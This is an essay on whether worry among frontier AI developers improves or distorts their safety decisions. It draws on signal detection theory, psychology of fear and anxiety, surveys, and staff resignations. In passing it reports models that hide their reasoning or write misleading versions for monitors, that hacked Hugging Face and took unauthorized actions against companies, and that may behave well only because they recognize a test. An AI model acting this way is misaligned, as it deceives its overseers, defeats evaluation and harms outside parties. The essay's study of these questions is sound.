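# Does worry among AI developers improve or distort their safety decisions?

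## What counts as worry, and what counts as a better safety decision

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People at these labs have to judge whether each new model is dangerous, and what to do if it might be. Many of them say the technology frightens them, and some of these people help decide what happens to a model next. Psychologists have studied for decades how fear and anxiety change judgment, and safety researchers have long argued about how uneasy a good manager in a hazardous industry should be. But nobody seems to have measured AI developers' worry together with the quality of their safety decisions, so the evidence has to come mostly from people in other jobs. The answer also depends on what "worry" and "better" mean.

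### The decisions at issue

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 overview of the company's safeguards, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff), external deployment (release) and the response to incidents. Judgments about danger come up at every stage.

The earliest decision is whether to start, continue or pause a training run. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In late September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

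Safety decisions include which tests to run and when to stop testing. OpenAI first thought its Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability it labels "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then ran more evaluations and concluded that Astra did reach that level, which meant stronger safeguards before release. The safety decision that gets the most attention is whether to release a model at all.

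The last kind of decision, whether to escalate a warning to someone who can act on it, is the most frequent and the least visible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an escalation rule. Monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams, and they must pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

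Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent the misbehavior that may require a pause like OpenAI's. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the two companies disagree about how dangerous their models are or about how much danger justifies a pause, and worry could affect either judgment.

### Anxiety, fear, worry and dread

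Fear is a response to a definite threat, while anxiety is an unpleasant apprehension about an uncertain one. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance*, a 2025 review, distinguishes them by timing, with fear reacting to present danger and anxiety anticipating it. By that standard, most of what AI developers mean by being scared is anxiety, although an engineer who watches an agent break out of its test environment may well feel fear. Psychologists also distinguish state anxiety, which a person feels now, from trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious.

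Researchers who study risk taking mostly ignore the difference between fear and anxiety. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, pooled 68 samples with 9,544 participants and noted that experimenters rarely, if ever, ask people to rate the two feelings separately. The results did not differ between studies that used the word "fear" and those that used "anxiety". Experiments on "fear" are therefore usable, if slightly imprecise, evidence about anxiety.

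Worry is the part of anxiety that consists of repeated thoughts about what might go wrong. Hirsch and Mathews (2012), in *A cognitive model of pathological worry*, describe these thoughts as mostly verbal, typically a string of "what if" questions. People vary continuously in how prone they are to worry, so a worried developer isn't necessarily ill. An older definition by the psychologist Thomas Borkovec and colleagues, quoted in *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale*, adds that worry is an attempt to mentally solve a problem whose outcome is uncertain and possibly bad. This is much like what a safety tester does, except that worry also feels bad and is hard to stop.

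Dread is the distress of waiting for a bad outcome or imagining it, especially a catastrophic and uncontrollable one. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, treat it as a burden that grows for as long as the uncertainty lasts. In British survey data, they found that the more people's displeasure at expecting losses outweighed their pleasure at expecting gains, the more risk-averse and impatient they were. *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* describes an experiment with real electric shocks in which 26 of 33 participants preferred to have the same pain sooner, and would accept more of it to get it over with. A team that dreads the verdict on its model might therefore hold the model back, or might rush the verdict to end the wait.

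### Worry and the belief that risk is high

A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely or how bad an outcome is, and a person can give a high one without feeling worried. A developer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% could lie awake worrying about it, while a more pessimistic colleague who puts it at 20% sleeps well.

Surveys about other hazards find the same separation between worry and perceived risk. *Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) reported that the two correlate only weakly, even when both questions concern the same hazard. *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* (Salali, Uysal and Bevan, 2021) surveyed 1,088 people in the UK and 3,935 in Turkey during the first wave of COVID-19. The correlation between people's estimates of their chance of catching the virus and their anxiety about the pandemic was 0.20 in the UK and 0.22 in Turkey, so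 each accounts for only 4 or 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation is low partly because the anxiety scale also covered jobs and relatives.

In the same survey, people with more pandemic anxiety reported more precautions, such as staying at home (correlations of 0.22 and 0.21), while people who gave a higher chance of infection reported barely any more than the rest (0.05 and 0.00). This is some evidence against the view that estimates drive behavior, but it does not prove that anxiety made anyone careful. Respondents were recalling what they had done at the start of the epidemic, and a person who stays at home has good reason to lower their estimate afterwards.

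Worry may also be linked to how bad people think an outcome would be, but not to how likely they think it is. Hirsch, Perman and colleagues (2015), in *Delineating the Role of Negative Verbal Thinking in Promoting Worry*, trained habitual worriers to dwell on either good or bad outcomes of their main worry. Those who practiced good outcomes rated what they feared as less bad, but their ratings of its probability did not change. If AI developers are similar, asking them only for a probability of disaster would miss much of the effect of their worry.

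A risk estimate also differs from a risky choice. Wake and colleagues give the choice between a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $20 as an example of a risky decision, and guessing how likely thieves are to break into an unlocked car as an example of estimation. A lab director who grows anxious might still believe that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm but become less willing to accept that risk. We can eventually test the director's estimates by their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but we can't test willingness to accept risk in the same way because it also depends on what the director thinks is at stake.

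### Worry about the model and worry from elsewhere

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes integral emotion, which comes from the decision at hand, from incidental emotion, which carries over from something else. It cites a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky in which people read upbeat or grim newspaper stories and then estimated how many people die of various causes. The grim stories raised the estimates for all causes, including those unrelated to the story.

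Incidental worry, such as a reviewer's distress over a divorce, should not affect the decision to release a model. Integral worry is harder to judge because it is sometimes informative. A tester may feel uneasy about a transcript before being able to explain why. But integral worry can also mislead, and Lerner and colleagues mention people who are afraid to fly and drive instead, although driving the same distance is far more likely to kill them.

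Much of the worry at AI labs is about where the whole technology is heading, and it fits neither category well. A reviewer who brings that worry to a meeting about one modest model is not necessarily worried about anything that model could do. The worry is integral to that decision only to the extent that releasing the model makes the feared future more likely.

### Discrimination and the decision threshold

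Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, split any yes-or-no diagnosis into two parts that can vary independently. Discrimination is how well a judge tells dangerous cases from safe ones. The decision threshold is how much evidence of danger the judge needs before acting. If discrimination stays the same, a lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. In their breast-screening example, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50.

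Better discrimination is better whatever one's values are. A threshold is good or bad only relative to how common the danger is and what each mistake costs. Swets and colleagues give the standard formula for the best one:

best threshold = (share of safe cases ÷ share of dangerous cases) × (stakes in a safe case ÷ stakes in a dangerous case)

The threshold in this formula is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the case were dangerous than if it were safe. The stakes are the benefit of the right decision plus the loss from the wrong one.

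Suppose a lab reviews 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and its tests give each model a warning score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for the safe models and 1.5 for the dangerous ones. The lab blocks every model that scores above its threshold.

A relaxed team that sets the threshold at 1.5 misses 5 of the 10 dangerous models and blocks about 6 of the 90 safe ones. A worried team with the same skill sets the threshold at 0.5, misses about 1.6 dangerous models, and blocks about 28 safe ones. The worried team avoids 3.4 misses but makes 21.8 more needless blocks, or about 6.4 for each miss avoided. It therefore does better than the relaxed team only if a miss does more than about 6.4 times as much harm as a needless block.

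Worry might also make the team read its test results less well. If dangerous models then average only 1.0 on its scores and the threshold stays at 0.5, the team misses about 3.1 of them. The table gives a needless block a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 20.

| Team | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, threshold 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 106.0 |
| Worried, threshold 0.5 | 1.6 | 27.8 | 59.5 |
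| Worried, threshold 0.5, weaker discrimination | 3.1 | 27.8 | 89.5 |

At this ratio the worried team does better than the relaxed one even with impaired judgment, but the impairment removes nearly two thirds of the gain. The impaired team also does barely better than if it had blocked all 100 models without testing them, for a loss equal to 90 needless blocks. Its caution is an improvement only if a miss is worse than about 11.4 needless blocks, compared with 6.4 for a worried team with unimpaired judgment. At a ratio of 10, worry helps if it only lowers the threshold, but does slight harm if it also weakens discrimination.

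Too much worry can also make decisions worse. With full discrimination and a ratio of 20, the formula puts the best threshold at a score of about 0.2, so the worried team's 0.5 is if anything a little high. A much more alarmed team that blocked everything above −1 would miss almost no dangerous models, but it would block about 76 safe ones, for a total loss of 77.

All of this takes the cost ratio as known, but the ratio is what people at a real lab argue about. Someone who thinks a miss could mean a global catastrophe will put it in the thousands, and under the formula the lab should then block nearly everything. Someone who thinks holding back a model lets a less careful rival take the market will put it much lower. Salali and colleagues repeat a well-known evolutionary argument for the first view, the "smoke detector principle". A forager who flees from an imaginary predator loses a few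 calories, while one who ignores a real predator dies, so a good alarm should go off falsely quite often. The argument works as long as false alarms do little harm. Shelving a finished model for six months does much more harm than pausing a run for an hour on a doubtful alert, so the same worry could be excessive for the first decision and about right for the second.

Researchers can measure how well people tell signals apart separately from their threshold for reporting one. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, reanalyzed an experiment in which people identified high and low tones and earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high one. People with significant anxiety or low mood told the tones apart about as well as the comparison group (discrimination scores of 3.5 and 3.6). The most profitable threshold for saying "high"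 was −0.4, but the comparison group averaged −0.13 and the anxious or low-mood group 0.05, so both said "high" too rarely, the second group more so. Locke and Robinson could call this a bias because the experimenters had fixed the payoffs, but nobody fixes the payoffs for an AI lab.

Anxiety does not always change discrimination or threshold. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, participants judged aggressive behavior while under threat of an electric shock. The threat raised their average anxiety rating from 14.1 to 38.1 but had no significant effect on either.

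### Decision paralysis

Both teams in the example at least reach a decision. Decision paralysis means delaying or avoiding a decision when the benefits of more thought or information no longer outweigh the drawbacks. A third meeting about the same evidence is probably paralysis, but a long pause to run a test that could change the decision is not.

The effect of paralysis on safety depends on whether training continues while people deliberate. Failing to decide in effect permits the run if training continues, and blocks it if training stops by default. The 30-minute rule that Fortune describes makes pausing the default in advance, so a team that cannot decide has in effect chosen to pause.

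### What a study would have to measure

A study that answered the question directly would need all of the following, and most of them are hard to get.

- Reviewers' worry at the time of the decision, with a note of what it is about, and their trait anxiety separately. The Climate Change Worry Scale shows that a questionnaire can target worry about a single issue.
- Their risk estimates, with likelihood and severity apart, before they hear what colleagues think.
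- What they then did: which tests they asked for, whether they escalated, what they chose, and how long they took after the last useful piece of evidence came in.
- The relative costs of a miss and a needless block, which the lab would have to write down beforehand. Otherwise everyone can call their own threshold the right one.
- A source of worry that is independent of the evidence. Dangerous models presumably make people both more worried and more cautious, so a plain correlation between the two would prove little.
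- The truth about each model. Swets and colleagues insist on cases with known outcomes, and on establishing the truth without help from the diagnosis under test. A blocked model never gets the chance to do harm or to turn out harmless, so a lab's own records cannot supply this. Researchers could instead plant models with dangerous behavior that they had built in on purpose, and see who catches them.
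- A lot of cases. With only 10 dangerous models, the gap between 5 misses and 3.1 is well within what chance would produce. To detect it reliably, each group of reviewers would have to judge about a hundred dangerous models.

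## How common worry is among AI developers

Staff at frontier labs have described their worry to reporters and in resignation posts. Fear of the technology is common among the employees who speak up, some of them senior, but the share of their colleagues who feel the same is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a study that asked a random sample of lab employees how anxious they are, though one small survey covers people in related jobs.

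### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from late November, gives the broadest account, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. The models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would trick them, and that many of today's safeguards would then stop working.

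Staff are debating two main options. The companies could restrict their most advanced models to internal use, perhaps selling outsiders narrower products for business or science, or they could stop training new models entirely. Other insiders think the control problem can be fixed.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's first point is a fair objection to internal-only use because, as Mills notes, unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

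Two dozen sources is a very small sample of two companies with thousands of employees. Some of the sources work elsewhere, and "many employees" is their impression of other people's views. People who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than average. But some worried employees will keep quiet, especially after the dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three then warned of a "chilling" effect on staff. There is no way to tell which of these two biases is larger.

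The sources also mostly gave Axios judgments about the models, which people can hold calmly. The clearest emotion in the report is about management, with employees saying they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote in a public post that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would act as responsibly.

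Researchers had resigned from AI labs with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

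People at Google DeepMind said much the same. Neel Nanda, a research scientist there, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team that month, 刘 (2026) reported in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Engels has long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%.

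Marks's remark about seniority matters most here because senior people make most safety decisions. If he is right, an average across all employees would understate the worry among those who decide whether to train or release a model. But his remark is one manager's impression of one company, and as a research lead he probably hears more from worried colleagues than from relaxed ones.

All these percentages are risk estimates, which correlate only weakly with worry in studies of other hazards. Coxon, however, did describe fear. In Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, he recalls that the job at first felt much like any other mathematical research. By the time he left, he thought he might be really frightened of the next model the company trained, and if not that one, then certainly the one after. He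 told the BBC that his former colleagues were frightened too, and that some were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

AI developers can believe that AI is dangerous well before they feel worried about it. In February 2026 Hieu Pham, then at OpenAI, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing" (quoted in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). The word "finally" suggests that Pham had known the argument for some time.

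Resignations are a poor measure of worry. Of the eight people in the New York Magazine interviews, some left because they feared a loss of control, others because they objected to military contracts, and others because they thought they could study unemployment better from outside. They had known about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them. According to Huxiu, they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Many worried employees could therefore stay at a lab because they trust its management, and calm employees could leave because they don't.

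### Strain among the people who test models

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI companies' frontier models, had taken leave or sought professional counseling because of psychological difficulties. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we creating a monster?") (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, relays the report and also describes anxiety and burnout among researchers who develop AI.

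This is the closest evidence there is on people whose whole job is to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it is thin. "Several" has no denominator, and in any organization of a few hundred people, a few will be on leave for mental health reasons in a given year. The paper's four sources also gave two kinds of cause: the intense testing before each new model comes out, and AI spreading and improving faster than staff had expected. A tester who works until midnight for three weeks before a launch may make worse decisions because of worry or because of lack of sleep, and the remedies are different.

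### A survey of people in high-impact causes

The most detailed psychological figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. He discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers addressing major global problems. The respondents worked on what the podcast calls high-impact causes, including AI safety, animal welfare and community building. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

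Of these respondents, 54% reported anxiety or worry around their work and 59% reported some experience of burnout. The most common difficulty was switching off after work, which 68% reported. The median respondent selected six difficulties, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. 80,000 Hours interviewer Luisa Rodriguez had also talked to therapists who treat people in these fields. They described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which clients compulsively check the news and feel they cannot slow down.

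With about 80 answers, the 54% has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points from chance alone. Self-selection could matter more. If people who feel anxious about their work were twice as likely as others to complete a survey about psychological difficulties, a result of 54% would mean that only 37% of the whole group were anxious. The true figure could also be higher than 54% if the people under most strain had no time for surveys.

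The figure most relevant to decisions seems to be the 52% who said their difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity. But the question covered every difficulty listed, including guilt and the fear of being an impostor, so it doesn't isolate worry. People were also rating their own performance. And productivity may not reflect the quality of safety decisions, since someone who gets less done because of anxiety might still judge a dangerous model correctly, and people might feel highly productive while approving models too fast.

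These rates are broadly similar to those found in surveys of early-career academics, although the questions in those surveys were different.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% had such thoughts frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% had anxiety or worry around work | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder in one survey, 17% had clinically significant symptoms in another |
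| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

If young academics who study medieval trade or soil bacteria are about as strained as people who work on human extinction, worry about extinction may not be the main cause. Long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs could produce most of the strain. There is also reason to be suspicious when people attribute their exhaustion to the fate of humanity, because that is more flattering than attributing it to a bad manager.

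Defenders of the dramatic explanation reply that academia is an unusual baseline because it is notorious for low pay and produces far more PhDs than permanent posts. AI safety has plenty of money, they argue, so similar rates of distress would suggest that it has some extra source of distress. But much of the work in AI safety is also insecure, which weakens this argument. Organizers of training programs expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months, while a 2025 estimate put the number of full-time staff at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at only about 1,100.

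Job insecurity is a weaker explanation for worry at the frontier labs, where most researchers have well-paid permanent jobs. They also work long hours and face competition, so workload could still explain a good deal of their worry. Comparing lab staff with equally busy engineers who don't think their product might kill anyone would help test this, but nobody seems to have done it.

Some worry at the labs is also unrelated to catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that writing code was part of his identity and that he was shaken to realize AI systems would do it much better. A general anxiety questionnaire would also detect this worry, although the worry doesn't show whether a particular model is safe.

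### Larger samples

The largest group of lab employees to express concern together signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

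Far more people signed the statement than Axios could interview, and they gave their names. But a signature only shows agreement with one carefully worded sentence. A calm engineer might sign because being able to slow or stop development is a sensible precaution, while a terrified one might refuse because the statement did not demand a stop. The total also doesn't show how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign.

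Surveys of AI researchers in general have much larger samples and show less worry. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of them thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In response to an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", most respondents did not name existential danger, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

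These results don't carry over well to the labs in 2026. The respondents worked in universities, companies and governments in more than 90 countries, so frontier lab staff can only have been a small part of the sample. They answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived and long before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. An open question about the greatest worry also records only one or two answers from each person, so a researcher who was very afraid of extinction but slightly more afraid of disinformation might not have mentioned extinction.

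More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted since the 2024 results, but the two surveys asked different things, and a person can consistently believe that AI does more good than harm and that its developers should slow down.

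The wording of a question can change the answers a lot. In 2022, AI Impacts, which has repeatedly polled machine learning researchers, asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 5%. When asked specifically about this happening because humans lost control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. One route to extinction cannot be likelier than all routes together, so the more vivid wording probably raised people's answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to a later round of the poll on similar grounds, arguing that asking about "extinction" at all plays up that danger. In that round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

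*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey, by the communications agency Movchan, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting. But the question grouped safety concerns with concerns about capability and accuracy.

### Whether the alarm is sincere

Many people in the industry suspect that the alarm is partly marketing. A company that says its product might end the world is implying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spent 2026 preparing to go public. Sceptics also ask why, if the companies believe in the danger, they keep spending enormous sums on stronger models. 刘 reports both arguments.

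Coxon anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a passage that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He said that executives and senior researchers tend to tone down what they tell the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their worry. He explained the spending by pointing to the race among developers. Someone who expects a less careful rival to build the technology anyway can fear it and still build it.

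The race argument explains how a sincerely worried person could keep training models. It is also very convenient for the companies, because it turns every reason for fear into a reason to go faster. So the fact that the labs keep training models is weak evidence for or against their sincerity.

The behavior of the staff is better evidence. Anonymous sources gain no fame from talking to Axios, and telling a reporter that their bosses will put profit before safety is unlikely to be good publicity for the company. Coxon gave up his job. It is hard to see all these people as part of a publicity campaign. But the sceptics' strongest claim is about the companies, which can make good commercial use of their employees' fears even if those fears are sincere.

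Sincere people can also have mixed motives without knowing it. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that feeling you have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world is very attractive, because it gives life meaning and connects you to others who share the idea. This would apply to Greenberg's respondents at least as much as to anyone at a lab.

Other critics accept that the fear is real but think it is mistaken. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested that Coxon was no more an authority on extinction than a person who services air conditioners is on the climate. He has a point about Coxon, whose expertise was in making models more capable, but the argument is weaker against Hubinger and Marks, whose job is to study whether people can control models. Delangue later offered to help with Amodei's proposals for a slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips the labs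 buy, has called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", according to The News International.

### Worry that the evidence may justify

Widespread worry among AI developers would suggest distorted judgment only if they had little to worry about. By September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions against real companies during tests, and Nolan writes that these incidents had alarmed many researchers inside the labs. People who became more anxious after that may have been responding reasonably to what had happened.

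Greenberg makes a similar point about cognitive behavioral therapy, in which therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against the feared event. This reduces the fear for many clients, but Greenberg thinks it is unhelpful for people who worry about AI, since most of them have already weighed the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. Greenberg also says, however, that vigilance prepares the body for drastic action and does harm when it never ends. On this view, a developer could be right about the risk and still be in poor condition to make decisions about it.

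Timing can't show how much of the worry is a response to evidence, because colleagues also influence one another. Hubinger and Marks posted their endorsements in direct response to Coxon, and other lab employees soon joined in. They may all have reached their views independently and waited for someone to go first, or some may have become more worried because people they respect were worried. In the second case, thirteen hundred signatures would represent far fewer independent judgments.

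These sources also don't link a person's worry to a decision about a particular model. They mostly record choices to sign something, speak out or resign. Having resigned, Coxon no longer has any say in what Anthropic trains. Engels went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as did Joe Benton, who had led an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI systems smarter than people. Both can now examine the labs' work from outside, but if the most worried people keep leaving, less worried colleagues will make the labs' safety decisions.

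## Theories of how worry changes judgment

Psychologists and organizational researchers have proposed several theories of how worry changes judgment, mostly with voters, students, patients or companies in mind. Applied to AI developers, some of these theories imply that a worried reviewer will overestimate a model's danger. According to others, the reviewer will study the evidence more carefully, or dwell on it without reaching a conclusion. More than one theory can be right, because a decision has several stages and worry may affect each of them differently.

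### Feelings as evidence of danger

The simplest theory is that people treat their feelings as information. Schwarz (2010) sets out this view, which he first developed with Gerald Clore, in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*. To judge something, people in effect ask themselves how they feel about it. But they notice their feelings more readily than the sources of those feelings, and they usually assume that a feeling is about whatever they are looking at. On this view, a reviewer who is anxious after a bad night would mistake some of that anxiety for a reaction to the model whose transcripts they are reading, and would rate the model as more dangerous.

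This theory predicts that anxiety should stop affecting reviewers' estimates once they attribute it to lack of sleep. If the estimates stayed high anyway, the anxiety must have worked in some other way, perhaps by bringing bad memories to mind. Reviewers may also wrongly blame a bad night for unease that the model caused. People with little other information tend to overcorrect, which would leave the estimate too low.

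Schwarz expects feelings to matter most when people are rushed or distracted, and least when they are experts with plenty of other information. AI developers are experts on models, but nobody has much experience of catastrophes that models cause, so it is unclear whether developers' expertise makes worry less likely to influence their judgment.

The effect of a feeling also depends on the question people ask themselves. Testers who ask whether they have done enough will take their unease as a "no" and keep testing, but if they ask whether they are enjoying the work, they will take the same unease as a reason to stop.

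Schwarz adds that bad moods signal that something is wrong, which makes people drop their routines and attend to details. Worry should therefore raise people's risk estimates and make people form them more carefully. But he bases this part of the theory mainly on sadness, and it may not hold for anxiety.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed a similar "affect heuristic", in which people judge a hazard by the good or bad feelings it evokes. Schwarz objects that nobody can test this cleanly using feelings about the hazard itself, because a hazard that frightens people also has frightening properties, and people may be responding to those properties rather than to their fear.

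### Feelings that bypass the estimate

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that worry can change behavior directly, as well as by changing what people believe. People's estimates of a risk depend largely on how likely and how severe the outcome is. Their feelings about it depend hardly at all on probability, and more on how vividly they can imagine the outcome, how soon it might come and whether they have been through something like it. Feelings about a risk can therefore differ from estimates of it, and when they do, people often act on their feelings.

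Suppose a lab director watches a recording of an agent wiping a company's servers and becomes reluctant to release the model. If a report then lowered the estimated chance of an accident from 5% to 1%, the director might remain almost as reluctant. The theory would be wrong if people's caution followed probabilities as closely as their estimates do.

Loewenstein and colleagues focus on emotions that people feel while deciding, as distinct from emotions they expect to feel later. A director who holds a model back to avoid future regret is weighing a consequence, which ordinary theories of rational choice can handle. Those theories account less easily for dread that the director feels while deciding.

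On this theory, fear is not always harmful. It steers people away from options that occasionally bring large losses, which is useful when those options are also worse on average. But fear has also led many employees to keep their retirement savings out of shares and miss substantial gains. Whether fear of releasing a model is closer to prudence or to the savers' mistake depends on how much harm comes from releasing an unsafe model and how much from blocking a safe one, and the theory can't determine either.

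### Fear and anger

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner thought Schwarz's original comparison of good and bad moods was too crude, because two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects. *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making* (Han, Lerner and Keltner, 2007) summarizes their appraisal-tendency framework, in which each emotion makes people see a situation in a particular way, and this way of seeing carries over to later, unrelated judgments. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and outside one's control, while anger comes with a sense that one knows what happened and that individuals are in control.

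The framework therefore predicts that frightened people will give higher risk estimates and angry people lower ones, and *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) tested this prediction. The distinction matters at AI labs because some of the employees who spoke to Axios expressed fear about the models and distrust of their executives. If the distrust turned into anger, the framework implies that they would start to see the models as less dangerous, even while criticizing the company more loudly. A general questionnaire about distress would not detect this shift.

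The framework also predicts that fear will affect judgments that depend on uncertainty or control, such as estimates of risk, but not judgments of fairness. If frightened people also became harsher about who deserves a bonus, that would be evidence against the theory. Because fear makes people feel uncertain, it should also lead them to think harder and rely less on shortcuts such as trusting an expert's word.

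Schwarz accepts that specific emotions carry specific information, so his remaining disagreement with Han and colleagues is mostly about how easily people can correct for them. He expects a specific emotion to affect unrelated judgments less than a vague mood does, since people usually know what they are afraid of, and he thinks that naming the emotion can be enough to stop the effect. Han and colleagues agree that awareness helps but suspect that people seldom achieve it, because they lack the motivation and find it hard to observe their own judgment. They also expect fear to stop affecting other judgments once the problem that caused it has been solved. Fear about superintelligence could therefore keep affecting a person's other judgments, because that problem remains unsolved.

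### Attention, effort and habit

Attentional control theory is about how well anxious people think. *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007) argues that worry takes up room in working memory, the limited mental workspace for holding and processing information. Reviewers who keep imagining the consequences of a mistake have less of this space for the evidence. But worry also motivates them to try harder. The theory therefore distinguishes the quality of a person's work from its efficiency, meaning the quality achieved for a given effort.

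The theory predicts that anxious people will often do as well as calm ones but need more time or effort. Their results should get worse only when a task is so demanding that they have no effort to spare. The theory would be wrong if anxiety harmed easy and difficult work equally. It also implies that offering anxious people a bonus will help little, since they are already trying hard.

Eysenck and colleagues describe two systems of attention, one guided by a person's goals and one that responds to whatever stands out. Anxiety weakens the first and strengthens the second, so anxious people should find it harder to ignore distractions and to switch between tasks. Their ability to keep track of changing information should suffer less.

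Anxiety draws attention away from a task unless the task involves threats, and a safety tester's job is to look for threats. A worried tester might therefore be quicker to notice a suspicious line in a log. However, Loewenstein and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Eysenck that anxious people also interpret ambiguous situations as threatening. If so, the tester would also flag more harmless lines, because worry would lower the threshold for flagging a line rather than improve the tester's ability to tell suspicious lines from harmless ones. Worry would probably help least with a model that behaves perfectly because it has recognized the test, since nothing in its transcripts would look threatening.

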